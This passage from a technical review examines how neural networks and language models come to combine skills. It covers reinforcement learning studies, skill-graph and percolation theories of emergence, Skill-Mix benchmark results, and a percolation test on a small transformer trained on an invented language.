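Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates the ability to combine skills or strengthens an existing one. Yuan and colleagues call the ability new, although their model started at about 5% on three functions and 1% on four, so it could already combine them sometimes. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught versions of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, by working backwards, or by either method. With reinforcement learning, the models taught both methods learned which to use and reached at least 95%, while those taught only one levelled off at 50 to 60% and never learned the other. This is evidence against reinforcement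 learning inventing new methods, though choosing between two methods is a different problem from chaining two skills.

In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained only with reinforcement learning barely learned to combine string functions, and its score stayed below 3% on chains of four. A model first trained on worked compositions reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning with half the training budget then raised that to about 50%.

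A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a model tries each problem eight times. If it succeeds on 2% of attempts, about 15% of the problems produce at least one success to learn from. If it succeeds on 0.01% of attempts, fewer than one problem in a thousand does. Both models could score zero on a short test, but the same training would improve only the first. Each improvement also produces more successes to learn from, so once the combination factor starts to rise, it could rise quickly. None of these experiments varied the starting success rate finely enough to look for a threshold.

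### Which combinations the data must contain

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, asked whether an ordinary feedforward network learns to combine subskills when given more data and more neurons. They built each task from a few modules chosen from a fixed set. Each module was a grid of weights, and the sum of the chosen grids defined a small network whose output the trained network had to reproduce. With 16 modules and three per task, there are 560 possible combinations. They trained the network on some of these and tested it on the rest.

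Accuracy on unseen combinations improved with more training tasks and, given enough data, with larger networks. The number of training tasks required grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a network can approximate the whole family of tasks with a number of neurons proportional to the number of modules, whereas memorising every combination would take exponentially more. They leave open whether training is guaranteed to find the compact solution.

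More data helped only if it covered the right combinations. If there are four modules and the training tasks pair only A with B and C with D, the data don't determine how A combines with C, however many examples of the two pairs the network sees. A task that pairs B with C would connect all four. Redhardt and colleagues proved that without such connections, different task families can produce identical training data, and in their experiments networks generalised less well without them.

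Their modules work in parallel and their outputs are added together, so no module has to pass a result to the next, which was the step Wang and colleagues' models had trouble with. Increasing model size alone doesn't always help, either. On visual puzzles, *COGITAO* (2025) found that networks with 25 million parameters were not notably better at new combinations than networks with 1 million, when each was trained on 100,000 examples.

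Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, worked out what happens when the missing connection arrives. His networks learn a position $\mathbf{x}_a$ for each entity and a displacement $\mathbf{r}$ for each relation. To learn that entity $a$ stands in relation $r$ to entity $b$ is to make

$$\mathbf{x}_a + \mathbf{r} = \mathbf{x}_b,$$

so the network follows two relations in a row by adding two displacements. Now suppose it has learned two groups of entities that share relations, with no fact that crosses between them. If every entity in the second group moves by the same amount $\mathbf{u}$, all the facts within that group remain true, because $\mathbf{u}$ appears on both sides of each equation. Every inference from the first group to the second is off by $\mathbf{u}$. The data leave $\mathbf{u}$ undetermined, and a single fact that crosses between the groups fixes it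 for all of these inferences at once.

Rydel tested this in 200 artificial worlds at each of three network depths. Before training on the linking fact, the networks correctly answered on average at most one of the 80 questions that crossed between the groups. After 30,000 more passes through the data with that fact included, they answered 78 to 80. Copies trained for the same time without it still answered at most one.

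The link determined all the answers at once, but the networks took time to find them. The median time to 72 correct answers was about 24,000 passes for one layer and 2,250 for three, and the theory predicted these times closely from the networks' initial weights. During the reorganisation, the network lost at least one previously learned fact in 468 of the 600 linked runs, and it recovered in all but one of those.

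This is a real discontinuity with training data as the control variable, but Rydel designed the worlds so that exactly one thing was undetermined. With ten separate groups, one fact would join only one of the 45 pairs. The theory also covers only linear networks and relations that add, and he leaves nonlinear networks, including language models, to future work.

### What this does to a forecast

If combining is a skill of its own, the product of a small model's subskill scores is an upper estimate of its composite score. Dividing the measured composite score by that product estimates the combination factor, which a developer can track across a series of models. The test has to be large enough to catch rare successes.

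The problems also have to be unfamiliar, because a model can sometimes answer familiar ones without combining subskills. When Llama 3 had to give a word's antonym in Spanish, Khandelwal and Pavlick could detect the antonym inside the model before it produced the Spanish word. But when it had to give the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director, even when the answer was right. Across tasks, the presence of an intermediate result was only weakly related to accuracy.

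The presence of an intermediate result inside a small model is therefore poor evidence that the model is about to combine its skills. In Wang and colleagues' models, the result was present long before it had much effect. A better candidate for a precursor is how strongly the result affects the answer, which researchers can measure by swapping the result and checking whether the answer changes to match. In Wang and colleagues' model, this effect grew as the model learned to generalise. In Redhardt and colleagues' networks, how easily a task's modules could be read from the internal state closely tracked success on new combinations. Neither study shows that the internal measure rises before the score does, which it would have to do to give any warning.

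Even a good internal measure would miss some changes. Yuan and colleagues raised accuracy on pairs from under 25% to 64% by changing the training problems without changing model size, so a trend across models trained on single skills would not have predicted the increase. In Rydel's unlinked networks, further training changed the distance between the predicted and correct answers by at most 5%. The warning was in the training data, which contained no fact connecting the two groups.

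## Skill graphs and the point at which skills connect

Redhardt and colleagues, and later Rydel, found that a neural network may be unable to combine the parts of a task until its training data connect them. Several theories of language models use a similar idea and describe a model's abilities with a skill graph, which links skills to the texts that need them or to one another. If links are added steadily to a random graph, most of it can become connected quite suddenly, so a skill graph might explain why a capability appears at a particular scale. Whether it can explain this depends on what the theory requires before a model can combine two skills.

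### Random texts and gradual improvement

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) starts from the fact that understanding even a short text takes several skills. One example, from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, is the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To work out who "they" are, a reader must resolve a pronoun, understand "because" and know something about councils and demonstrations. In the theory, an unknown process produces each text by drawing $k$ skills at random from a very long list and writing something that requires all of them.

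The theory measures a model's understanding of a text with multiple-choice questions, called cloze questions, such as "Who feared violence?". The model's competence on a skill is its success rate on these questions for randomly chosen texts that require the skill, and its competence on a pair of skills is its success rate for texts that require both. A wrong answer counts against every skill in the text, even if only one was at fault. Failing to combine skills also produces a wrong answer, so the theory doesn't have to define what combining them involves.

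The next step connects these answers to the training loss. The loss has a floor, since even a perfect model can't know which word a writer will choose. One published scaling law, fitted to DeepMind's Chinchilla models, gives the loss as

$$L = 1.61 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The 1.61 is the floor, and the other two terms are the excess loss. If parameters and data both grow tenfold, the total loss barely changes, but the excess loss roughly halves.

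Arora and Goyal make the strong assumption that errors on cloze questions closely track the excess loss. This is plausible, because a model that can't resolve pronouns will also mispredict many of the words around them. But they prove only that some set of questions with a related property exists, and they admit that those questions are fairly artificial.

A model that fails on 10% of texts might be slightly weak at every skill, or it might fail on every text that needs certain skills. Their main theorem (Theorem 8) shows that if texts draw their skills at random and there are far more texts than skills, only a limited share of skills can have error rates far above average, whichever texts the model fails on. If each text uses eight skills and the model fails on 10% of texts, then for at least 80% of skills it fails on at most about 31% of the texts that use them. If it fails on 5% of texts,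 that limit falls to about 16%.

To extend the guarantee to pairs of skills, Arora and Goyal join the texts two by two. A double text fails if either half does, so the failure rate roughly doubles, and halving the excess loss cancels this out. A double text also contains $2k$ randomly drawn skills, which one can regroup as $k$ random pairs. The theorem then applies to pairs exactly as it applied to single skills before. Repeating the step gives their Corollary 13:

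| Growth in both parameters and data | Excess loss | The original single-skill guarantee now covers |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | single skills |
| 10 times | 1/2 | pairs |
| 100 times | 1/4 | groups of 4 |
| 1,000 times | 1/8 | groups of 8 |

Training compute grows with the product of parameters and data, so the last row requires about a million times as much compute as the first.

The guarantee covers combinations that the model has never seen. In one illustration, a model becomes good at 10,000 individual skills after training on 10 billion tokens. A larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens should then perform well on most groups of eight of these skills. There are more than $10^{27}$ such groups, so almost none can have appeared in its training data.

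This theory predicts no threshold. Arora and Goyal say that performance on most tasks improves gradually with scale, and they prefer the term "slow emergence". Each halving of the excess loss doubles the size of the groups of skills covered. The theory guarantees only a lower bound on performance, so it doesn't rule out faster improvement or a jump in one combination. If actual performance follows the bound, a developer could use the current model's performance on single skills to forecast how well the next model, ten times larger, will handle pairs.

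### What Skill-Mix found

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could combine skills in a short text. They listed 101 skills with Wikipedia entries, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. For each question, they drew $k$ skills and a topic at random and asked for a text of at most $k-1$ sentences that showed all $k$ skills. GPT-4 graded the results. A text got full marks only if it showed every skill, stayed on topic and within the length limit, and made sense. Each model had three attempts at each combination, and the best one counted.

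| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | 5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 22% | 5% | 2% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |

These results are historical, and evaluators can raise $k$ in the test as models improve. The results agree with Arora and Goyal's theory in that stronger models could combine more skills.

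The predicted rate is harder to check. Meta trained the three LLaMA-2 models on the same 2 trillion tokens, so only the number of parameters varied. According to the Chinchilla formula, going from 7 to 70 billion parameters on that much data lowers the excess loss by about 30%. The model should then be able to handle groups of skills about 1.4 times as large, for example three skills instead of two. Yu and colleagues report that scores drop off at 2, 3 and 3 skills for the three models. This fits the theory, but such coarse numbers would fit many others. In addition, the theory is about understanding texts, whereas the test measures how well models write them.

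Where the drop appears depends heavily on the grading. LLaMA-2 70B scored 47% on three skills when it graded its own answers and 2% when GPT-4 graded them, although Yu and colleagues found GPT-4 to be the more reliable grader. Requiring everything to be right also makes the drop steeper. With credit for each skill, LLaMA-2 70B scored 62%, 46% and 44% on two, three and four skills, while its share of full marks fell from 28% to 2% to zero.

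A follow-up experiment changed the training data but kept the model's size fixed. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on texts by GPT-4 that combined up to three literary or rhetorical skills. They then tested it on combinations of other skills, such as reasoning and common sense, which had appeared only one at a time in the fine-tuning texts.

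| Further training | 1 skill | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% |
| Single skills only | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% |
| Combinations of up to three | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% |

Training on single skills nearly doubled LLaMA-2's single-skill score but hardly changed its score on combining three. If the skills worked independently, a single-skill score of 87% would predict about 66% on three, but LLaMA-2 scored 5%. Training on combinations closed much of the gap, even for combinations absent from the training texts. Single-skill training helped a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model more, raising its three-skill score from 8% to 20%. The general pattern for LLaMA-2 held when Claude 3 Opus graded the answers.

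Zhao and colleagues point out that the gains on four skills go beyond Arora and Goyal's theory, which doesn't cover combinations larger than those in the training texts. Neither experiment followed a model during its original training, a limitation that *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) notes in skill evaluations generally. The experiments therefore can't show whether the ability to combine skills appeared suddenly.

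### Learning skills by elimination

A threshold becomes possible if learning one skill makes others easier to learn. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (Liao, Chang and Hong, 2024) describes a learner that can learn a new skill from a text only if it already knows every other skill the text requires. Suppose one text requires only skill A and another requires A and B. The learner learns A from the first text and can then learn B from the second. If skills C and D appear only together, it never learns either. This procedure is called peeling, and engineers also use it to decode certain error-correcting codes, in which each recovered symbol can make another recoverable.

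The control variable is $R$, the number of training texts per skill. Let $\mu$ be the average number of skills in a text, and $u$ the share of skills that the learner still lacks at the end. An average skill appears in $\mu R$ texts. Each of these can teach the skill if the text contains no other unlearned skill, which has probability $e^{-\mu u}$. The skill stays unlearned if none of its texts can teach it. For a very large number of skills, the equations of Liao and colleagues therefore reduce to

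$$u = \exp\left(-\mu R\, e^{-\mu u}\right).$$

They solved their equations numerically and saw a sudden drop in errors when texts contained about three skills or more. Rearranging shows when this is a true jump:

$$R = \frac{-\ln(u)\, e^{\mu u}}{\mu}.$$

If $\mu$ is at most $e$ (about 2.72), $R$ rises steadily as $u$ falls, so the model always learns a few more skills from more data and there is no phase transition. With two skills per text, for example, the share of skills learned climbs from 40% at 0.85 texts per skill to 80% at 1.2. If $\mu$ is greater than $e$, the curve doubles back on itself, and the learned share must jump discontinuously from one branch to the other.

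| Average skills per text | Texts per skill at the jump | Skills learned, before and after | New texts understood, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.04 | 46% → 90% | 20% → 74% |
| 4 | 1.47 | 30% → over 99% | 6% → 99% |
| 5 | 2.46 | 23% → nearly 100% | 2% → nearly 100% |

When each text requires many skills, few texts require exactly one skill the learner lacks, so progress is slow at first. Eventually each new skill makes several more texts usable, and the learner acquires further skills from those texts in a cascade.

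The learner already knows some of the skills before the jump. With three skills per text, it knows 9% of them at 0.5 texts per skill, 24% at 0.9 and 34% at 1.0, so the share grows faster as the jump approaches. With five skills per text, there is less warning, because the learner goes from knowing under a quarter of the skills to knowing nearly all of them. A test of whole texts would give even less warning, since the learner would succeed on only 2% of them just before the jump.

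Liao and colleagues then link any two learned skills that appear in the same text. They ask when the links form a giant component, a connected cluster that holds a fixed fraction of all the skills, no matter how many there are. The percolation threshold is the density of links at which this cluster first appears. With an average of one skill per text, the giant component appears at about 1.5 texts per skill, when the learner already knows about two-thirds of the skills. With an average of five, the learner acquires and connects nearly all the skills at the same threshold. A model trained on simple texts could therefore have most of its subskills well before they are connected.

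The theory can also include specialist skills that depend on basic ones. In one example, texts contain an average of three skills and each specialist skill needs an average of three basic skills. Specialist training then has little effect until there is about one basic text per basic skill. Above that level, there is a second threshold at about one specialist text per specialist skill. A developer who looked only at the amount of specialist data would not see that the early failures came from having too few basic texts.

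### When a path between skills is enough

Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, also account for model size. A model learns small units of knowledge, called concepts, by peeling, and the number of concepts it can hold is proportional to its number of parameters. The concepts support skills at several levels of difficulty. Two skills at the same level become linked when their concepts appear together often enough in the training texts and the model has acquired the easier skills that both require.

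Nayak and Varshney then assert that composition is transitive. If a model learns from its training data to combine skill A with B and B with C, it can also combine A with C, even if it never saw them together. A model can therefore combine any skills joined by paths in the graph. Arora and Goyal also use a random graph, but their theory has neither this rule nor a threshold.

Suppose that each skill has an average of $c$ links, placed at random, and let $g$ be the share of skills in the giant component. A skill is outside the giant component only if none of its neighbours is inside. The number of neighbours inside averages $cg$, and the probability that there are none is $e^{-cg}$. So

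$$g = 1 - e^{-cg}.$$

Zero always solves this equation, but a positive solution exists only if $c$ is greater than 1, so the percolation threshold is $c = 1$. The skills form many small clusters below the threshold, while above it one cluster contains a share of the skills that grows with $c$.

If a task needs $m$ randomly chosen skills, the model can combine them whenever all $m$ are in the giant component. Its accuracy is therefore at least $g^m$:

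| Average links per skill, $c$ | Share connected, $g$ | Lower bound on accuracy with 2 skills | Lower bound with 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.74 |

The phase transition is continuous, meaning the connected share rises from zero at the threshold instead of jumping. It grows about twice as fast as $c$, so at $c = 1.1$ it is still only 0.18.

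On a test that requires five skills, even the change of slope disappears. The lower bound on accuracy reaches 10% only when $c$ is about 1.6, and 90% when $c$ is about 4. If the bound is close to the true accuracy, a developer watching that test would see a smooth rise that begins well after the transition.

Nayak and Varshney nevertheless plot a near-step in accuracy as models grow. Much of this steepness comes from how the links form. Suppose there are 1,000 skills and two of them become linked after appearing together 1,000 times, roughly the values the paper uses for its most advanced skills. Every pair is expected to appear together equally often, so most pairs reach the requirement at nearly the same scale. Raising the expected number of joint appearances by only about 1%, from roughly 907 to 917, takes the average skill from one link to three. If some pairs were much more common than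 others, as they surely are in real text, the links would form over a wider range of scales and accuracy would rise more gradually.

The theory meets one requirement for a real transition by specifying an order parameter other than the task score, namely the share of skills in the giant component. Nayak and Varshney accept Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that the choice of metric can create an apparent jump, but they maintain that an underlying ability to compose skills undergoes a phase transition regardless of the metric.

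### Smooth rises and several plateaus

Most benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, which may need skills from different levels. In this theory, each level has its own graph and crosses its threshold at a different model size. The benchmark score is a weighted average of the performance curves for all the levels.

Harder levels connect later partly because they depend on easier ones. A link between two advanced skills requires the prerequisites of both to be in the giant component of the level below. If each skill has four prerequisites, the link needs eight. When 80% of the lower level's skills are in the giant component, all eight prerequisites are there about 17% of the time, and this rises to about 61% when the share is 94%. Moderate progress on easy skills can therefore produce a large change in hard ones.

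Nayak and Varshney give an example with 100 levels of skill. When the questions cluster around level 50, the separate steps combine into one smooth rise. When 40% of questions cluster around level 20, 40% around level 60 and 20% around level 95, the score rises in stages. It levels off near 40% once the model can answer the easy group, and again near 80% once the model can also answer the middle group. A smooth benchmark curve is therefore compatible with sharp transitions in the underlying abilities, and separating the questions by difficulty should reveal those transitions.

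Nayak and Varshney take a plateau as a sign that further emergence is possible, which is weaker than predicting it. The questions the model still fails may need skills that a larger model will connect, or they may have wrong answer keys or depend on information missing from the training data. The overall score looks the same in either case, so to tell them apart, an evaluator would have to check whether the model is making progress on the skills those questions need.

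### How much the path rule assumes

Transitivity is the theory's least secure assumption. In a random graph of 1,000 skills with an average of two links each, the path between two skills in the giant component typically has about ten steps. If each step worked 90% of the time, the model could combine the two skills only about 35% of the time. Paths are longest near the threshold, so imperfect transitivity would weaken the capability at the point where it is supposed to emerge.

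A limit on the length of the path would remove the threshold. Suppose a model could combine two skills only if they were linked directly or shared a neighbour. With 1,000 skills and three links each, the connected cluster would still exist, but the model could combine only about 1% of pairs, instead of the 88% that the unlimited rule gives.

The experiments by Redhardt and colleagues and by Rydel support a weaker version of the rule, in which connections in the training data help. But these connections are not enough if the model lacks an internal mechanism for using them. Wang and colleagues' model never learned to combine facts that appeared only individually in training, even though those facts shared entities with facts it could combine.

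Zhao and colleagues' results pose the opposite problem for the rule. Their practice texts combined literary and rhetorical skills, so the texts added no links between the reasoning and common-sense skills used in the test. Scores on combinations of those skills rose anyway. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to combine skills. Further training may instead have brought out an ability the model already had. Either way, the ability to combine two skills depended on more than the links between them.

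The assumption of random links has some support. To estimate how often combinations of skills appear in a large public collection of web text, Yu and colleagues assumed that skills occur independently, and they checked this for pairs. That check doesn't establish independence for larger groups. Some skills are also far more common than others. Of their 101 skills, 17 occurred in at least 5% of the texts.

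The path rule can overestimate which skills a model can combine when some skills are very common. If nearly every text requires pronoun resolution, then nearly every skill is linked to it, and a path through that skill joins almost any two others. Even a small model should then be able to combine almost everything, which small models can't do. The theory avoids this problem by treating all skills at a given level as equally likely to connect. A more realistic version would have to explain why sharing a common skill doesn't make two others easy to combine. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), which reuses the giant component to analyse reasoning, still assumes that links form independently.

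None of these theories describes how a neural network learns. Arora and Goyal take the fall in loss from a scaling law. Nayak and Varshney leave training time out. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that real models learn by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters, and that their own learner cannot partly learn a skill. They also say their scaling law covers the amount of training text but not the number of parameters.

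The threshold depends heavily on the learner. If the learner can learn from texts with two unfamiliar skills instead of one, the threshold for texts with an average of five skills falls from about 2.5 texts per skill to 0.6. A developer therefore can't use the graph alone to predict the scale at which a real model will cross the threshold. Lubana and colleagues have looked for a percolation threshold in a small transformer trained by gradient descent, which is a more direct test.

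### What small models should be able to combine

Below the percolation threshold, the path theory predicts that a model can combine some skills but only within small clusters. The average size of these clusters follows from counting outwards from a randomly chosen skill. It has $c$ neighbours on average, those have about $c^2$ further neighbours in total, and so on. Including the skill itself, the cluster has an average size of

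$$1 + c + c^2 + c^3 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-c}.$$

This gives 2 skills at $c = 0.5$ and 10 at $c = 0.9$. With 1,000 skills, two chosen at random are in the same cluster about 0.1% of the time at $c = 0.5$, about 0.9% at $c = 0.9$, and at least 34% at $c = 1.5$. A small model should therefore succeed on closely linked skills and fail on nearly all random pairs. Just below the threshold, a test of 100 random pairs would often show no successes.

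In this theory, clusters of skills grow before the threshold is reached, and their growth could in principle show how far away it is. At $c = 0.9$, a skill has an average of 0.9 direct partners but can be combined with an average of 9 other skills, ten times as many. At $c = 0.5$, the ratio is two. A developer who measured this ratio in a series of small models could estimate $c$ for each one and extrapolate to the threshold at $c = 1$. This requires a list of skills, a record of which ones appear together in the training data, and a test that separates failures to combine skills from failures of the skills themselves.

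In a finite graph, the transition is spread over a range of $c$ around 1. By a standard result for random graphs, the width of this range is of order $S^{-1/3}$, where $S$ is the number of skills. The width is about 0.1 for 1,000 skills and 0.01 for a million, so the transition narrows as skills are added, unlike the rise produced by multiplying token probabilities. For a model with a few thousand relevant skills, the range would be wide enough to give some warning, provided that scale increases $c$ gradually. If $c$ rises from 1 to 3 with a 1% change in joint appearances, as in the example above, a developer who trains only a few models of very different sizes will probably miss this warning.

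Existing Skill-Mix results can't confirm the pattern, because the researchers chose skill combinations at random and didn't sort them by how closely the skills were linked. Zhao and colleagues' figures allow only a rough check. Before further training, their LLaMA-2 model scored 17% on pairs of literary and rhetorical skills, 28% on pairs of other skills and 24% on pairs drawn from the whole list. These figures imply a score of about 26% on pairs that mix the two groups. If skills connected mainly within their own group, the model should have scored lower on the mixed pairs. But the samples were small, and whether two skills belong to the same group is a poor measure of how often they appear together in training texts.

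A better test would compare two sets of skill pairs, none of which appear together in the training data. In the first set, both skills appear in training with the same third skill. In the second, no path connects the two skills. The evaluator would match the sets for how well the model performs each skill alone. The path theory predicts success on the first set and failure on the second. If the model has learned a general ability to combine skills, it should do about equally well on both.

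## A percolation threshold tested on a small transformer

Skill-graph theories predict when skills become connected, but not whether a neural network changes its behaviour at that point. Lubana and colleagues looked for such a change in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained it on an invented language, so they knew exactly which links the training data contained.

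### Three conditions for emergence

They first proposed a definition. A capability is emergent as data, compute or parameters increase if it meets three conditions:

1. Performance on a task that needs the capability improves discontinuously.
2. Several tasks improve in this way at the same time.
3. The model learns a regularity in the data, and the improvement coincides with that learning.

The second condition excludes a jump on only one test. If a model improves on several tasks at once, they probably all depend on something it has just learned, as every writing task depends on grammar.

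The conference version uses "discontinuously" where the preprint had "nonlinear". Almost every learning curve bends somewhere, so "nonlinear" is too easy to satisfy. "Discontinuous" is too strict, because finite-size rounding smooths every real transition, and even the paper's own theory predicts a continuous one. In practice, the criterion was a steep rise or sudden change of slope that appeared in several measures at once.

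The definition also differs from the physics that inspired it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) separates "knowledge-out" emergence, in which simple, uniform components produce new properties (as when identical particles form a crystal), from "knowledge-in" emergence, which depends on complex structure or inputs (as when a network learns regularities from its training data).

### The language and the tasks

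The language has a grammar, which fixes the order of the parts of speech, and type constraints, which determine which words can go together. In English, for example, a man can walk but a telephone can't. The language's own words are invented and have no such meanings. A typical sentence is "eAdj19 subj5 has pAdj7 descriptor1496", which gives subject 5 the property 1496.

The 900 entities (subjects and objects) and 18,000 descriptive properties are divided equally among ten classes, so each class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties. Under the descriptive constraints, an entity can have any property in its class, but in training it appears with only 15% of them, or 270, chosen at random. A model has to infer the other valid pairs, which never appear in training. Relative constraints determine which subjects and objects can go with each of 200 verbs.

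The model learned three tasks. In free generation (80% of the training examples), it wrote any valid sentence. In unscrambling (10%), it put shuffled words back in order. In conditional generation (10%), it wrote a valid sentence containing given words.

The two-layer transformer trained on 128 newly generated sentences per step for up to 100,000 steps, and the published curves average three runs. Sentences almost never repeated, unlike in the grokking experiments, so the number of steps also measures the amount of data.

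### Grammar, then verbs, then properties

The model began to write grammatical sentences within about 100 steps. It was still poor at unscrambling and conditional generation, although the share of words it put in the right position had started to rise.

At about 1,000 steps, when grammaticality first reached its maximum, accuracy on the relative constraints jumped from almost zero to perfect, and the loss on free generation dropped suddenly. Soon after, scores on the two narrower tasks rose suddenly on every measure. These gains came mostly from sentences that join a subject and an object with a verb, which require no knowledge of properties. Accuracy on the descriptive constraints stayed slightly above 10%, about what a model would get by picking properties at random from ten equal classes.

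The model learned the descriptive constraints last, after about 10,000 steps. Accuracy then started to rise in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps and reached 30 to 35%. Performance on the two narrower tasks began to improve again slightly later. Their losses also fell, but too little to see without enlarging the curves.

The percolation theory applies only to the descriptive constraints, where the change was a bend in the curve. The paper has no comparable model for the much steeper jump at 1,000 steps.

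### Whether the model inferred unseen pairs

Lubana and colleagues argue that memorised pairs can't explain a score of 30 to 35%. About a quarter of the sentences are descriptive, so by step 10,000 the model had seen roughly 320,000 of them, covering at most 243,000 different pairs. If memorising a pair takes four sightings, the model could have memorised about 80,000 pairs, or 5% of the 1.62 million valid ones. Adding the 10% it would get by chance gives a score of 15%. With two sightings per pair, the limit is about 20%. Memorising every pair in the training data would give only 25% by this calculation.

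This calculation suits a test of whether the model recognises a valid pair picked at random. But in free generation, the model chooses the pair. A model that had memorised a few pairs could write only those and pass every check, so a score above 25% doesn't by itself prove that it inferred anything.

The probabilities the model gave to complete sentences are better evidence. Lubana and colleagues compared sentences whose pairs could appear in training with sentences built from any valid pairs, most of which could not. The model gave the first group only very slightly higher probabilities, and it gave much lower probabilities to sentences that broke the type constraints. This suggests that it had learned something about the classes as well as individual pairs, although a score for a whole sentence can hide a difference in one word.

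### Inference along a path

In the percolation model, entities and properties are nodes, and a link joins an entity to a property once the two have appeared together in training. Suppose the training sentences describe a man walking, a stoic man, a lawyer walking and a telephone ringing. None describes a stoic lawyer, but a path connects lawyer to stoic through walking and man, so the transformer could infer that a lawyer can be stoic. No path connects lawyer to ringing, so the transformer has no basis for inferring that a lawyer can ring.

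Lubana and colleagues write the links as a matrix $D$, with a row for each entity and a column for each property. An entry is 1 if the pair has appeared and 0 if it hasn't. In the example, with rows for man, lawyer and telephone and columns for walk, stoic and ring,

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The inferences available after $n$ rounds are the non-zero entries of

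$$T^{(n)} = (DD^{T})^{n} D.$$

The matrix $DD^{T}$ counts the properties that each pair of entities shares, and multiplying it by $D$ passes properties between entities that have at least one in common. The entry for a stoic lawyer changes from 0 to 1 after one round, but the entry for a ringing lawyer stays at 0 after any number of rounds.

A giant component forms when these paths can keep spreading. Suppose that each of the $|E|$ entities and $|K|$ properties in a class has a probability $p$ of being linked. An entity then has about $p|K|$ properties, and each of those leads to about $p|E|$ other entities. Going from entities to properties and back multiplies the number of entities reached by $p^2|E||K|$. If this factor is below 1, the spread dies out. The threshold is therefore

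$$p_c \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{|E||K|}},$$

at which point the class has about $\sqrt{|E||K|}$ links. With 90 entities and 1,800 properties, that is about 402 links out of 162,000 possible ones, or 0.25%.

The self-consistency equation for the giant component, extended to two types of node, gives the shares below. The last column assumes that a quarter of the 128 sentences in each step are descriptive and that these are spread evenly over the ten classes.

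| Links in one class | Entities in the giant component | Properties in it | Pairs joined through it | Training steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 402 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 130 |
| 483 | 47% | 12% | 6% | 150 |
| 805 | 96% | 35% | 33% | 260 |
| 1,610 | nearly 100% | 59% | 59% | 520 |
| 4,025 | nearly 100% | 89% | 89% | 1,400 |

If the transformer could infer a pair as soon as a path connected its two members, descriptive accuracy would have started to rise at about step 130 and been close to 90% by step 1,400. But accuracy was near chance at step 1,400, and even much later it had reached only about a third. The percolation model therefore predicts, at best, how the timing of the transition changes with the size of the language, not when the transition happens.

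Perhaps a link forms only after a pair has appeared several times in training. If it takes four appearances, the figure used for memorisation above, a class reaches 402 links at about step 7,300, close to the observed timing. But this assumption alters how the threshold changes with the size of the language, so it conflicts with the main test of the theory.

### The exponent that fits and the one that doesn't

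The theory predicts that the step at which descriptive accuracy begins to rise is proportional to $\sqrt{|E||K|}$. Lubana and colleagues tested this with languages that had 14,800 to 38,800 descriptive properties and a fixed number of entities. The transition should therefore come about 1.6 times as late for the largest language as for the smallest.

Dividing the number of steps by the square root of the number of properties lined up the points where descriptive accuracy began to rise, an alignment physicists call a collapse of the curves. The same exponent, 0.5, worked with 1,800 entities instead of 900 and with two classes instead of ten. Learning of the grammar and the relative constraints didn't shift, as expected, because neither depends on the number of descriptive properties.

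How strong this evidence is depends on which other exponents it rules out. Simple alternatives predict a delay as well:

| What the model needs before it can infer or recall a pair | Exponent | Delay from smallest to largest language |
|---|---|---|
| A path of any length | 0.5 | 1.6 times |
| A path through only one other entity | 0.67 | 1.9 times |
| A path of any length, with each link seen four times | about 0.85 | 2.3 times |
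| To have seen the pair itself | 1 | 2.6 times |

The range of languages was narrow, so these predictions are not far apart. The researchers also judged the collapse by comparing curves rather than fitting a starting point to each one. None of their measures directly gives the size of the giant component, so they also rescaled the vertical axis in some plots, which makes a collapse easier to obtain. With that rescaling, exponents from 0.5 to 1 worked about equally well for the average probability of a correct property, but 0.5 aligned the transitions better without it.

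The theory also predicts that doubling the number of entities should delay the transition by about 41%, which would be harder to match by accident. Lubana and colleagues trained models with 1,800 entities, but used them to repeat the test on properties and didn't report testing this delay.

Unscrambling did not follow the theory. The point at which the model began to unscramble descriptive sentences scaled with an exponent of 1.5, so it came about four times as late in the largest language as in the smallest. For this task, the researchers could also fit two straight lines to each curve and locate the bend, which gave an exponent of 1.4. With 1,800 entities, the exponent rose to nearly 2. Discussion of this shift appears in the main text of the preprint but not in that of the conference version.

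They have no explanation for these values, but suggest that the model must learn a mechanism for unscrambling on top of the grammar and type constraints, and that this takes longer in a more complex language. Other measures from the unscrambling task fit that idea. The model's ranking of the correct property followed the 0.5 exponent, even though its success at the task didn't. The transformer seems to have learned the classes on a different schedule from the ability to use that knowledge. The percolation model predicts only how the schedule for learning the classes changes with the size of the language.

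### How far the result extends

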